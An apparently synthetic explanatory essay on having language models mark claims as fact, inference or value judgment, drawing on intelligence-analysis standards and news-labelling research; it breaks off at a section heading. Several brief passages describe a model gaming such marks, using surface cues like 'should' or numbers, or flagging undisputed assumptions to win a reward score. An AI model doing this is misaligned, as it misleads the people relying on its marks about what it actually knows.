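# Training language models to mark each claim as fact, inference or value judgment

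## What the three marks mean and why a model would use them

Language models tend to write in the same tone whether they are repeating a statistic, guessing at a cause or giving advice. Developers can ask or train a model to mark each claim in an answer as a fact if it reports something checkable, an inference if it is a conclusion the model drew, or a value judgment if it depends on a view of what is good. Similarly, US intelligence analysts work under a directive to keep information apart from judgment, and newspapers have long labelled opinion.

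Here is an invented example. A town council gives a model a police report and asks whether to cut the speed limit on Mill Road from 50 to 30 km/h. Without marks, the answer reads:

> Police recorded 14 injury crashes on Mill Road from 2021 to 2025. A 30 km/h limit would prevent about one injury crash a year. The road is dangerous. The council should lower the limit.

With marks, it reads:

> Police recorded 14 injury crashes on Mill Road from 2021 to 2025 *(fact)*. A 30 km/h limit would prevent about one injury crash a year *(inference)*. The road is dangerous *(inference and value)*. The council should lower the limit *(value)*.

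A *claim* here is the smallest part of an answer that a reader can judge on its own, so one sentence may hold several. A *factual claim* is one that evidence could prove or disprove, so it may be false. If a clerk typed 14 where the police file has 41, a sentence that reports 14 is still a factual claim, though a false one.

The *fact mark* goes on a factual claim that the model has direct support for, without reasoning. The *inference mark* goes on a claim that the model reached by reasoning from facts and assumptions, including predictions and causal explanations. The *value mark* goes on a claim that depends on a standard of what is good, bad, better or right. Not every factual claim gets the fact mark. The estimate of one crash a year is factual, because the council could test it by lowering the limit and counting crashes for long enough to allow for yearly variation. But it gets the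 inference mark because the model reached it by reasoning.

"The road is dangerous" is hard to mark because it combines an inference about how likely people are to get hurt there with a value judgment that this much risk is too much. Two councillors could agree on every number and still disagree about that judgment. The answer above gives the sentence both marks. A writer could also split it in two, so whoever writes the marking rules has to choose between these approaches.

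The three-way split is much older than language models. S. I. Hayakawa taught a version of it in *Language in Thought and Action* (1949), a popular book on how words mislead. His *reports* are verifiable statements that exclude inferences and judgments. An inference is "a statement about the unknown made on the basis of the known", and a judgment expresses the writer's approval or disapproval. "Jack lied to us" contains an inference (Jack knew otherwise) and a judgment (disapproval of Jack). Hayakawa wanted students to replace such sentences with what they saw: Jack said he didn't have his car keys, and a few minutes later they fell out of his pocket. Marking lets the writer keep the original sentence as long as the reader can see which kinds of claim it contains.

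Hayakawa's care about wording still applies, though. A court record can settle whether Jerry "was convicted of theft", while calling Jerry a thief is closer to a prediction. For the same reason, the invented answer reads "police recorded 14 injury crashes" and not "there were 14 injury crashes". Police don't hear about every crash, so the second statement would be an inference from the first.

### Kind, source and confidence

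A mark answers the question of what kind of claim something is. It is easy to run this together with two other questions: where the claim came from, and how likely the model takes it to be true, which is its *confidence*. The council's answer could have included any of these:

| Claim | Kind | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police recorded 14 injury crashes from 2021 to 2025 | Fact | The police report | High |
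| Before 1987 the limit was 40 km/h | Fact | One newspaper column, written from memory | Low |
| A 30 km/h limit would prevent about one injury crash a year | Inference | The crash count plus results from other towns | Moderate |
| With no change, at least one more injury crash will happen within two years | Inference | The crash count | Near certain |

The last row is a prediction, so it can't be marked as fact, but it is about as likely to be true as anything in the answer. Fourteen crashes in five years is 2.8 a year. If crashes continue at that average rate, independently of one another, the chance of at least one in two years is $1 - e^{-5.6}$, or about 99.6%. The old speed limit is a factual claim that the model repeats directly from a source, but it doesn't deserve much confidence.

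The separation isn't complete, because a claim marked as fact must have direct support, and support depends on the source. But a reader who sees the fact mark still doesn't know how good that support is.

Linguists run into the same problem. Past-tense endings on Turkish verbs depend partly on whether the speaker witnessed an event or learned of it indirectly. According to *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026), research on such endings often conflates the source of information with the speaker's commitment to it. A speaker may be quite sure of a second-hand claim if the person who passed it on is trustworthy.

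*The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) proposes a format for recording the basis of each claim. It distinguishes between naming a source, having a source that supports the claim, and having relied on that source. For example, a model could cite the police report for the 14 crashes, and the report could give that number, even though the model took it from a news story it saw in training. Ozturk and Aydiner belong to the organisation that builds the system they assess, and they have not yet run the human-rated tests of whether its evidence supports its claims, but the distinction doesn't depend on those tests.

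Ordinary users also mix these questions up. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confidence". Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer. The sample is tiny, but these responses suggest that a mark for the kind of claim needs to look quite different from a mark for confidence.

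### How a model comes to write a mark

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, its *parameters*, to make the token that really came next more probable. What the model learns is stored in those parameters, generally without a usable record of which page it came from. Many systems also search for documents when a question arrives and give them to the model along with the question. The model then writes its answer token by token, using both the documents and its parameters. In the Mill Road answer, the crash count could come from the police report and the effect of lower speeds from training.

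Developers have two main ways to change how a trained model writes. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on chosen examples, which in this case would be answers that already include the marks. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes answers, a person or program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

Either method can surely get a model to produce marks, since a mark is just a few more tokens. Getting marks that mean something is harder. A model could learn to mark sentences containing "should" as value judgments and sentences containing a number as facts. It would score rather well that way, even if nothing inside it kept track of whether it had read the number or made it up.

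### The case for marks

Different kinds of claim call for different responses. Councillors can look up the crash count, ask what assumptions went into the estimate, and decide for themselves how to weigh injuries against slower journeys. Leo Lo, a university librarian, makes this argument about whole answers in the Kansas Press Association's *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot's answer* (2026). Lo sorts answers into factual, interpretive, constructive (such as a draft eulogy) and strategic. When asked how much screen time is too much for teenagers, Google's AI first gave a limit of two hours and then explained that the quality of the time could matter more. The question looked numerical but needed interpretation, and the answer kept the same tone throughout. Lo proposes that readers sort answers themselves, whereas a model that used marks would sort each claim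 for them.

People seem to bring all kinds of questions to these systems. In *What do people want to fact-check?*, Ghafouri, Sallami and colleagues (2026) let 457 people submit any statements they were unsure of to an AI fact-checker. Of the 2,473 claims submitted, 21.4% were moral judgments, speculative predictions or other claims that evidence could not settle. A true-or-false verdict on such a claim would be spurious, but a value or inference mark would at least be the right kind of reply. The percentage is rough because a single language model assigned all the labels, with no human annotation to check them against.

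There is also some evidence that assistants lose the distinction when their sources had it. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, journalists graded four assistants' answers to news questions and found significant problems with telling opinion from fact in 6% of them. In one answer, Microsoft's Copilot took a claim from an interview with a politician, that NATO membership gives the best security guarantees in modern history, and stated it as fact. Sourcing problems were about five times as common in mid-2025, at 31%.

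### The main doubts

The most basic worry is that a model may be unable to identify where its claims come from. When a document and the model's training agree, the model writes the same words whichever one it used, so nobody can tell which it was from the text alone. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) is named after this problem.

Something inside the model may still differ. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a one-sentence document and a simple question, such as the capital of France, then asked each model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. They altered the model's stored working state after it answered the first question and before they asked the second. Deleting or swapping the document's part of that state never changed the reply to the second question. Swapping in the question-and-answer part from another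 run, with identical words but a different document, changed it every time. The replies therefore depended on a trace left over from producing the answer, not on a fresh look at the document.

That is mildly encouraging for fact marks, because it means there is a signal to train on. It doesn't measure accuracy, since the experiment kept only runs where the model had already given the expected reply. The trace may also show only that a helpful document was available, not that the model used it.

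Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, got a worse result from six open models. The models saw some complete word pairs and made up the second word of others. When asked straight away, they recognised all of their own words. When asked after a whole block of pairs, they correctly attributed only 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the supplied ones, where guessing would give 50%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and word pairs are very different from claims about road safety, but the drop in accuracy suggests that a model should mark each claim as it writes it, not afterwards.

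Then there is the worry that the lines between the marks are too blurred for anyone to apply. This one is measurable: give two people the same claims and see how often they choose the same mark. Raw agreement flatters them, since they would sometimes match by luck, so researchers usually report *kappa*:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of claims on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose each labeller marks 60% of claims as fact, 30% as inference and 10% as value. Chance agreement is then $0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$. If they actually agree on 82% of claims, kappa is $(0.82 - 0.46)/(1 - 0.46)$, or about 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

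The news study hints at this difficulty, since the share of answers with significant opinion-as-fact problems ranged from 1% to 17% across the participating broadcasters. The EBU and BBC think that differences in how organisations read the rating scale probably account for some of the spread in their results. In the fact-checking data from Ghafouri and colleagues, only 4.5% of the claims were normative, while evidence could not settle 21.4%, so being uncheckable is a poor sign that a claim is a value judgment.

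Even correct marks would not reveal what Hayakawa called slanting, which is selecting facts that favor one side. An answer could mark every claim correctly and still sway the council by reporting the 14 crashes but leaving out that traffic on Mill Road had doubled.

Finally, readers may ignore the marks or trust them too much. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues found that confidence labels and source indicators slightly affected how people saw an answer, and that the effects disappeared once people learned whether it was correct. Overtrust is a particular concern with signals that only imitate reliability, because a model can produce them effortlessly.

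A model can add a sign of reliability to a claim whether or not it has support for the claim, and a reader who sees the sign may not check. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), 31.9% of 368,644 chatbot replies appeared to appeal to some source or authority, while 1.33% included a web address. The detector for such appeals was right only about two-thirds of the time in a small audit. Correcting for this would lower the 31.9% to roughly a fifth, which is still many times the share of replies with a web address.

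### What researchers have tested

No published study appears to have trained a model on exactly these three marks and then measured how readers reason with them. In the closest training experiments, the marks show confidence rather than the type of claim. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic text in which symbols flag each claim as confident or uncertain. In models above roughly 300 million parameters, reasoning with many "uncertain" symbols tended to accompany answers that made fewer claims and got more of them wrong. In a 56-million-parameter model, the symbols were uninformative.

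Models do less well with ordinary hedging words. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models struggle to match these words consistently to distinct levels of internal confidence, and that the match shifts with the task and its difficulty. Larger models used the words more consistently but were no better at distinguishing between confidence levels.

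## How intelligence analysts separate information from judgment

US intelligence agencies have worked on a version of this problem since at least the early 1950s. Their analysts write for presidents and generals who mostly can't inspect the evidence. Like people reading a chatbot's answer, these readers must rely on the wording alone to tell which statements came from the evidence and which are the writer's conclusions.

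### Kent and the words for odds

From 1952 to 1967, Sherman Kent chaired the Board of National Estimates, which oversaw the agencies' joint reports on major questions. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), he described a briefing officer who points to a map and makes three statements. The first is that there is a new airfield at that location with a 10,000-foot runway. The second is that it is almost certainly a military airfield. The third is that the country that built it could easily lengthen the runways and turn it into a strategic base, and sooner or later probably will.

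Kent thought the first statement was about as close to indisputable fact as anyone can get, since a camera had recorded the runway. The second has a definite answer, but the officer doesn't know it. All the aircraft on the field are military, which is strong circumstantial evidence, perhaps 90% of the way to certainty. The third may not have an answer yet, because the other government may not have decided. A model using the three marks would label the first statement a fact and the other two inferences. Those labels wouldn't show a difference Kent cared about, which is that more evidence could settle the second statement but only time could settle the third.

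The words analysts used to express odds troubled Kent most. In March 1951 an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked what odds that meant, Kent said 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This startled the chairman, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the board members who had approved the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

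Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to assign numbers to the words. They started with eleven phrases but dropped that scheme because the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. Their second chart had five bands, including "probable" for 75% (give or take about 12 points) and "almost certain" for 93% (give or take about 6). They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible but had odds nobody could estimate, and they banned adjectives in front of it.

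Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, objected that this gave language a bogus precision. Kent had little patience with them but conceded that many readers are poets too, and will take away a general impression however carefully the writer picks the word. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* surveyed the meaning of such phrases at about the same time and found general agreement on "probable" and some equivalents, but much disagreement elsewhere.

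Kent also noticed that writers hedge twice. If "we believe" and "likely" each mean 75%, then "we believe it likely" should mean $0.75 \times 0.75$, or about 56%, which no writer intends. Kent ruled that "likely" gives the odds and "we believe" only expresses modesty. Language models often write "I think it's likely", and a reader can't tell whether "I think" marks the type of claim, lowers the odds further or is only polite.

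Kent had a different objection to words like "appears", "suggests" and "reportedly". They let a writer draw a conclusion without taking responsibility for it. "Let the judgment be unmistakable and let it be unmistakably ours," he told the people who wrote the estimates.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, after about three weeks' work, the agencies issued an estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. One of its main conclusions was that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons". Searchers found no stockpiles of either after the invasion of 2003.

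The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compared the estimate with the reporting it was based on. Most of what analysts knew about the programs dated from before the 1991 Gulf War. They also knew that Iraq had lied to inspectors and was trying to buy equipment with both civilian and military uses. From this they concluded that Iraq had kept its old weapons. The committee considered that conclusion reasonable but objected that the estimate presented what analysts thought as what they knew.

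This example supports marks less than it seems to. A CIA biological weapons analyst did tell the committee's staff that "we assess that Baghdad has" the weapons would have been more accurate. But the "key judgments", the summary at the front of the estimate, ended with a list of confidence levels, which the Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints. The list put Iraq's possession of the weapons under "High Confidence", so anyone who read the whole summary could see that this was a judgment made with high confidence.

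Most of the analysts the staff interviewed also thought that extra time would have improved the wording without changing the basic judgments. The committee blamed a shared presumption that Iraq had active programs. Analysts who found no clear evidence of weapons took this as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. Marking a claim as an inference doesn't correct a bad inference, but it can show readers who are deciding whether to go to war which claims to question first.

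Simply marking claims as inferences would have helped less with what the committee called layering, or basing one judgment on another. The estimate's judgment that Iraq had restarted chemical weapons production and stockpiled up to 500 metric tons was based largely on an earlier judgment that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002. That earlier judgment was based largely on another, that the presence of a certain tanker truck was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity.

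Suppose each of these three steps had an 80% chance of being right if the one before it was. The chance that all three are right is then $0.8^3$, or about 51%. Iraq could have been making chemical weapons even if the truck had nothing to do with them, but then the truck would not be evidence of it. Marking the last claim as an inference would be correct, but readers would not learn that it rests on two other inferences.

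Then there is the matter of what happens when somebody shortens the text. The agencies released a public version, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), in the same month. The committee set the two side by side:

| Classified estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|
| "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" | "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts" |
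| "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production of mustard, sarin" and other agents | "Baghdad has begun renewed production of chemical warfare agents" |
| "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" | "Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" |

In the classified text, the analysts acknowledged having "little specific information" on the chemical stockpile. The public text gave a tonnage without that caveat. The committee concluded that removing the caveats misrepresented the analysts' judgments to the public.

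Kent's office had once worried about this. It had to publish tables of guesses about another country's nuclear weapons and feared that someone would separate them from the surrounding warnings, so it printed a notice in red across the tables. A mark on each claim follows the same principle and should survive copying better than a disclaimer at the top. But it could still be lost, as "we judge" was, even though that phrase was part of each sentence in the classified estimate.

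### Directive 203

Congress responded to the September 11 attacks and the Iraq estimate with the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. One provision, now in the U.S. Code, calls for regular reviews of finished intelligence reports to check, among other things, whether each report properly distinguishes the underlying intelligence from the analysts' assumptions and judgments.

The same law created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which made this a rule for analysts in June 2007 by issuing Intelligence Community Directive 203. The first version required analysts to give their level of confidence in a judgment and explain the basis for it, but it didn't define the levels, and the agencies settled on different criteria. ODNI replaced that version in January 2015.

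The third of nine "tradecraft" standards in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) is that analysts should clearly distinguish statements of underlying intelligence information from assumptions and judgments. An *assumption* is a supposition that an analyst uses to frame or support an argument, and a *judgment* is a conclusion based on the information, the analysis and the assumptions.

The standard does not define underlying information, but in practice it is whatever the analyst received rather than concluded, whether or not it is true. Much of the 2002 reporting on mobile biological weapons plants came from one human source, code-named Curve Ball, whom US intelligence could not question directly. Under the directive, "A source reported mobile plants" would be information. The estimate said "Baghdad has mobile facilities", which is a judgment that the source was right. The third standard requires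 analysts to separate the two statements, but this does not help a reader decide whether to believe the source. The first standard addresses that by requiring analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources.

Analysts should explicitly state any assumption that is the "linchpin" of the argument or that bridges an important gap in the information. They don't have to list every assumption, because the list would be endless. For each one they state, they should explain what it would mean for the judgment if the assumption turned out to be wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name *indicators*, which are things that would change the judgment if detected.

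Applying this to the Iraq estimate might have produced something like: "We assume that Iraq is hiding its programs. If it is not, the lack of evidence may mean that the programs are dormant." The committee faulted the estimate for leaving out the second possibility. Analysts could write both sentences without special insight if a rule required them to.

Assumptions fit awkwardly into the three-mark scheme. The model can't mark "Drivers will obey the new limit" as a fact, because it has no direct support for the claim. But it didn't infer the claim either, because its reasoning starts there. Marking the claim as an inference suggests that readers can inspect an argument for it, when it would be more useful to tell them that there isn't one.

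The second standard covers uncertainty. Analysts who express likelihood must use one of two sets of terms:

| Likelihood | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
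| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to stick to one set of terms, and anyone who mixes the sets must add a disclaimer. Its probability bands differ from Kent's. An event with an 85% chance was "probable" on Kent's chart but is "highly probable" on ODNI's, so a reader who knew only one of these official tables would misread the other.

Analysts may also state a *confidence level*, such as "high confidence", but they must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. They use "likelihood" for the chance that the event happens and "confidence" for how solid the basis for that estimate is. For example, someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with high confidence that the chance of heads is 50%, while someone handed a strange, possibly bent coin might give the same estimate with low confidence. A chatbot's "85% confidence" is usually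 closer to what analysts call likelihood.

### The Mill Road answer under the directive

If an intelligence analyst answered the town council's question about the speed limit, it might go like this:

> Police recorded 14 injury crashes on Mill Road from 2021 to 2025, though others may have gone unreported. If the limit stays at 50 km/h, at least one more injury crash within two years is almost certain. A 30 km/h limit is likely to prevent about one injury crash a year. I am assuming that drivers would slow down as much as those in other towns that lowered their limits. If they slowed down less, the new limit would prevent fewer crashes. Speed measurements in the first few months would show whether the assumption holds. I have moderate confidence in the estimate of prevented crashes because the evidence on speed comes from other towns.

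This is more than three times as long as the original. Most of the extra length explains the assumption about drivers, which the short answer left out and which a sceptical councillor would probably most want to dispute. The confidence level has its own sentence, as the directive requires.

The sentences have no labels, so the reader has to recognize each kind of claim from the words "recorded", "is likely" and "I am assuming". This reads better than tags, but the distinction is harder for a program to check, and an editor is more likely to remove it by accident.

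The scale doesn't quite fit either. At the past rate of crashes, the chance of at least one more in two years is about 99.6%, but the top band stops at 99%, so "almost certain" is only the nearest term. A strict reviewer could also object that "about one injury crash a year" gives no range, so nobody can say whether the estimate was right.

Two of the original claims have disappeared: that the road is dangerous, and that the council should lower the limit.

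### Why there is no mark for values

According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the US intelligence community does not make policy recommendations. The 2007 directive on analytic standards barred analysts from altering an assessment to advocate a policy, as FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX* reported at the time. The 2015 version adds that a preference for a particular policy must not influence analytic judgments.

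The directive's categories are information, assumption and judgment. Its "judgment" is roughly what an inference mark covers, whereas Hayakawa used the word for expressions of approval and disapproval. Anyone who uses intelligence reports as training examples would have to watch for this difference, since a model that learned "judgment" from them would put that label on forecasts.

Values can still shape an analysis that makes no recommendations. In June 2002 the CIA's Counterterrorist Center published a paper on Iraq and al-Qaida. Its introductory note described the approach as "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections, on the grounds that any link between the two could be very dangerous for the United States. The CIA office that covered Iraq preferred to rely on strongly supported reporting and did not endorse the paper.

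The two offices disagreed partly about how to read the evidence, but they also seem to have disagreed about whether it was worse to miss a real link or to report a false one. That is a value judgment, and it affected how much evidence they required for a claim that looked factual. Marking individual sentences would not reveal this judgment. The Counterterrorist Center disclosed the approach at the front of the paper, but someone still complained to the CIA's ombudsman that the paper misled readers by not making clear that the other office disagreed.

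A chatbot could follow the analysts' example and decline to say whether the council should lower the limit, but the council asked for its view. Value marks are meant for writers who answer such questions, and intelligence agencies have little direct experience answering them.

### Whether the rules work

ODNI reviews hundreds of reports against the nine standards. Its reviewers use a 26-page guide and score each report from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent) on every standard except the eighth. That standard, which covers accuracy, has levels without numbers. Two reviewers agree on a score and a third checks it.

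If the standards are clear, different reviewers should reach similar scores. Tim van Gelder, a member of an academic team called the SWARM Project, says nobody had published research on this before 2017. His team then studied it. In the team's paper *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues found poor agreement when individual reviewers used the scale. Combining the scores of three people who worked independently raised agreement to a reasonable level.

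Averaging helps because individual quirks partly cancel out. If $r$ is the reliability of one rater's score, the usual formula for the average of $k$ comparable raters is

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

With a hypothetical $r$ of 0.4, the result for three raters is $1.2/1.8$, or about 0.67. ODNI also uses three people, but they confer instead of scoring independently, so the result may not apply exactly.

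The formula only accounts for errors that raters make independently. If they all make the same mistake, their scores will agree but still be wrong. That is a real risk here. Raters in the study said that the scale encouraged box-ticking, and van Gelder gives the third standard as an example. To score it properly, a rater has to work out what assumptions a report depends on, which can be hard. A tired rater may just look for signs that the writer has separated information from assumptions, and give a higher score when there are more of them.

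It is hard to know how often this happens, because there is no independent measure of a report's quality to compare the scores with. In a second SWARM study, scores from the official scale broadly matched team members' evaluations by another method. Van Gelder counts this in the scale's favor, along with the decades of practical experience behind the standards, but concludes that outsiders don't know how valid the scale is in real use.

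Another criticism is that some standards combine separate things, such as describing sources and describing methods, while others overlap. Adding up the scores also lets a report with terrible logic make up the points elsewhere, for instance with good charts. Van Gelder suggests that for some purposes it would be quicker to start from full marks and take points off for specific problems.

These studies tested raters, not whether the rules help the people who read the reports. The record on confidence levels isn't encouraging. *Time for a Change*, an internal essay from 2019 that ODNI released in 2024, describes senior readers who were confused when a likelihood and a confidence level appeared in one sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, then a deputy director of national intelligence, required separate sentences for the two in some of the most important products. The 2015 directive extended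 the rule to everyone. Agencies were still issuing new guidance in late 2018, and according to the essay, the confusion had not gone away.

Part of the trouble is that likelihood and confidence aren't independent. The essay contrasts two forecasts about imaginary countries. An analyst can sensibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia. Saying with low confidence that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade makes no sense, because an analyst with so little evidence shouldn't be almost certain. Putting likelihood and confidence in separate sentences doesn't explain how they fit together.

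The paper also notes that most reports seemed to default to "moderate". Readers learn almost nothing from a label that appears on nearly every claim, even if it is correct each time. A model could make its inference mark just as uninformative if it learned to put it on every claim it might be penalized for.

### Scoring AI systems against the standards

Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, turned the nine standards into a checklist for AI systems, with the same scores from 0 to 3. Their example for the third standard is a system that sorts reports into topics and writes titles and summaries. It would score well if it clearly distinguished between the source reports and what it derived from them, for instance by stating how many reports a summary drew on and linking to them. Its documentation should also state the assumptions behind the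 choice of data and the design of the model.

This translation is sensible but coarse, because it separates only the summary as a whole from the reports as a whole. A summary can still mix a sentence copied from a report with a conclusion that appears in none of them, and a link at the bottom won't show which is which. Documents about the system's general design won't list the assumptions in a particular answer either. For example, the developers of a crash-analysis system could describe its training data perfectly without mentioning what an answer assumes about how Mill Road's drivers might behave.

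Blasch and colleagues applied the scorecard to three existing tools in what they call notional examples. A tool that matches chat messages to objects in surveillance video scored 1 for distinguishing information from judgment. An analysis platform called WATCHMAN scored 3, partly because analysts could mark their own updates to its results and because it helped people find documents without creating new sources. A tool that mainly finds documents can meet this standard more easily than one that writes its own sentences. The examples don't include a check on whether other raters would have given the same scores.

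Developers could train a language model this way by using the score as the reward in reinforcement learning. The box-ticking that van Gelder describes in tired raters would then affect the model's writing too, because training would favor any phrasing that reliably earned a 3. A model could learn to flag an assumption in every paragraph, choosing ones that nobody would dispute.

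## News and opinion labels and what readers make of them

Newspapers, unlike intelligence agencies, publish recommendations every day, and they have long kept them apart from the news. A news report covers what happened and who said what. An analysis explains why it happened or what may come next. An editorial gives the newspaper's opinion, a column gives its writer's opinion, and letters give readers' opinions. These categories are close to fact, inference and value judgment, but each label applies to a whole article rather than a single claim.

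Suppose a local paper runs three pieces: "Council to vote on speed limit", "Why Mill Road keeps having crashes" and "Cut the limit now". In print, the third piece is on the opinion page, so readers hardly need a label. Online, they may see only its headline and a picture in a feed, among friends' posts and stories from other newspapers.

In 2017, students at Duke University's Reporters' Lab collected 25 articles from the website of each of 49 publications and looked for labels such as "analysis", "opinion" or "review". Iannucci and Adair (2017), in *Reporters' Lab study finds poor labeling on news sites*, report that only 20 of the 49 labelled the type of article even once. These were 12 of the 25 local newspapers and 8 of the 24 national outlets. Only four of the 20 used such labels outside their opinion sections. Many of the publications without such labels gave only the section, such as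 sports, which identifies an article's topic but not its type. The count is now old, and 25 articles is a small sample of a large site.

A label that appears only on the publication's own site may also come too late. Most readers arrive through social media, according to advice from the American Press Institute, so the label has to appear in the post as well.

### How well people sort claims without labels

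Missing labels would matter less if readers could tell factual statements from opinions without them. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested this in early 2018 by showing 5,035 US adults five statements of each kind (Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues, 2018, *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*). A statement counted as factual if it could be checked, and as an opinion if it reflected the values and beliefs of whoever expressed it. Pew reminded respondents that it didn't matter whether they thought a statement was accurate or agreed with it.

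In the survey, 26% of respondents identified all five factual statements and 35% identified all five opinions, while 28% got two or fewer of the factual statements right and 22% got two or fewer of the opinions right. Mitchell and colleagues note that most people got at least three right in each set but call this only a little better than guessing. That seems harsh, because someone tossing a coin would get at least three right half the time, compared with 72% of respondents for factual statements and 78% for opinions, and would get all five right only about 3% of the time.

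The survey also included two statements that Pew called borderline. One was a prediction that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism in the US, which 74% of people called an opinion. The other was that voter fraud had undermined US election results, which 66% called an opinion. The three-mark scheme would mark the prediction as an inference, but respondents could choose only fact or opinion, and most chose opinion, as if evidence had little bearing on it. This is perhaps the survey's best argument for a third mark.

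Some statements that Pew classed as clear opinions also look like a mix of fact and opinion. One was that a $15 minimum wage is "essential for the health of the U.S. economy", which is partly a claim about what would happen without it. *Metacognitive Labeling of Contentious Claims* describes a study in which participants rated how factual each statement was and, on a separate scale, how much of an opinion it was. They didn't have to choose between the two, so a statement could score high on both.

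When people in the Pew survey classed a statement as factual, they overwhelmingly thought it was accurate. All five factual statements were accurate, but people also thought this of opinions they had wrongly classed as factual. When they classed a factual statement as an opinion, they mostly disagreed with it. Many people seem to take "factual" to mean "true" and "opinion" to mean "something I don't accept". A model's fact mark only means that the model has direct support for the claim, but readers may well take it as a guarantee that the claim is true.

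Party loyalty also affected how people sorted the statements. Among Democrats, 89% classified the statement that Barack Obama was born in the United States as factual, compared with 63% of Republicans. For the minimum wage claim, the shares were 37% and 17%.

Mettler and Mondak's *Fact-opinion differentiation* (2024) looked at these partisan errors more closely, using a 2019 survey that gave 2,500 people Pew's ten clear-cut statements and two new ones. On average, people sorted 59.9% of the twelve statements correctly, and 45.7% of them did no better than chance.

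The hardest statement was one of the new ones, "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old." It is a factual statement, though false, and only 26% of people classed it as factual. Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people saw it as a wrong opinion that others are entitled to hold. It was the only false factual statement of the twelve, so tests that use only true ones may overstate how well people sort statements.

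Mettler and Mondak scored each person's accuracy by subtracting wrong answers from right answers and dividing by twelve. Someone with nine right and three wrong scored 0.5, and anyone with six or fewer right scored zero. They scored partisan error similarly, by counting answers that treated the person's own side as having the facts or the other side as having opinions. The remainder was unbiased error, which is mostly guessing. The averages were 26.9% for accuracy, 28.5% for partisan error and 44.6% for unbiased error.

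The first two figures are slightly inflated, because luck alone sometimes produces seven or more answers of one kind. Pure guessing would average about 11% on each, less than half the observed figures.

People with more education, more knowledge of politics and higher cognitive ability were more accurate, but almost entirely because they guessed less. They showed about as much partisan error as other people. Partisan error increased with the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party's leaders and toward the other side's.

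People may not believe all their partisan answers. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair (2025) compare the problem to asking diners to rate only the food at a restaurant with excellent food and terrible service. Some will mark the food down because of the service. In the same way, a person asked whether a statement is factual may use the answer to show what they think of the statement.

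Graham and Yair tested this with 10,614 people in four survey experiments, two in the United States and two in Israel. One group only sorted the statements, while the other could first say whether each statement was accurate or whether they agreed with it. Giving people that chance narrowed the gap between political camps in all four experiments, significantly in three. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers inflate the gap by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. With 50% inflation, a real gap of 10 points would appear as 15 in a survey.

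People did not sort more accurately with the extra question, though, because it removed two kinds of answer that roughly cancelled out. Some people had known the right answer but given the wrong one to make a point. Others had also answered to make a point, but their answers happened to be right.

*Expressive Survey Responding* (2022), a review of related research on factual beliefs, concludes that there is only limited and ambiguous evidence that people answer insincerely on divisive political topics. When a change to a survey makes partisan answers rarer, the review argues, it is often because people treat such beliefs as interchangeable ways to justify the same loyalty.

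Either way, people's sorting was less partisan once they could say separately what they thought of the claim. This modestly supports showing a model's confidence separately from the mark for claim type, so that readers don't have to infer both from the same word.

People can also tell facts from opinions much better than the surveys suggest. In the experiments in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, participants correctly classed 89% of true informational statements as facts. They recognised 85% of social and political opinions but only 74% of general ones, which seemed harder to identify from their sentence structure. Readers' accuracy without marks therefore depends a lot on which claims a researcher picks.

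### What labels on articles change

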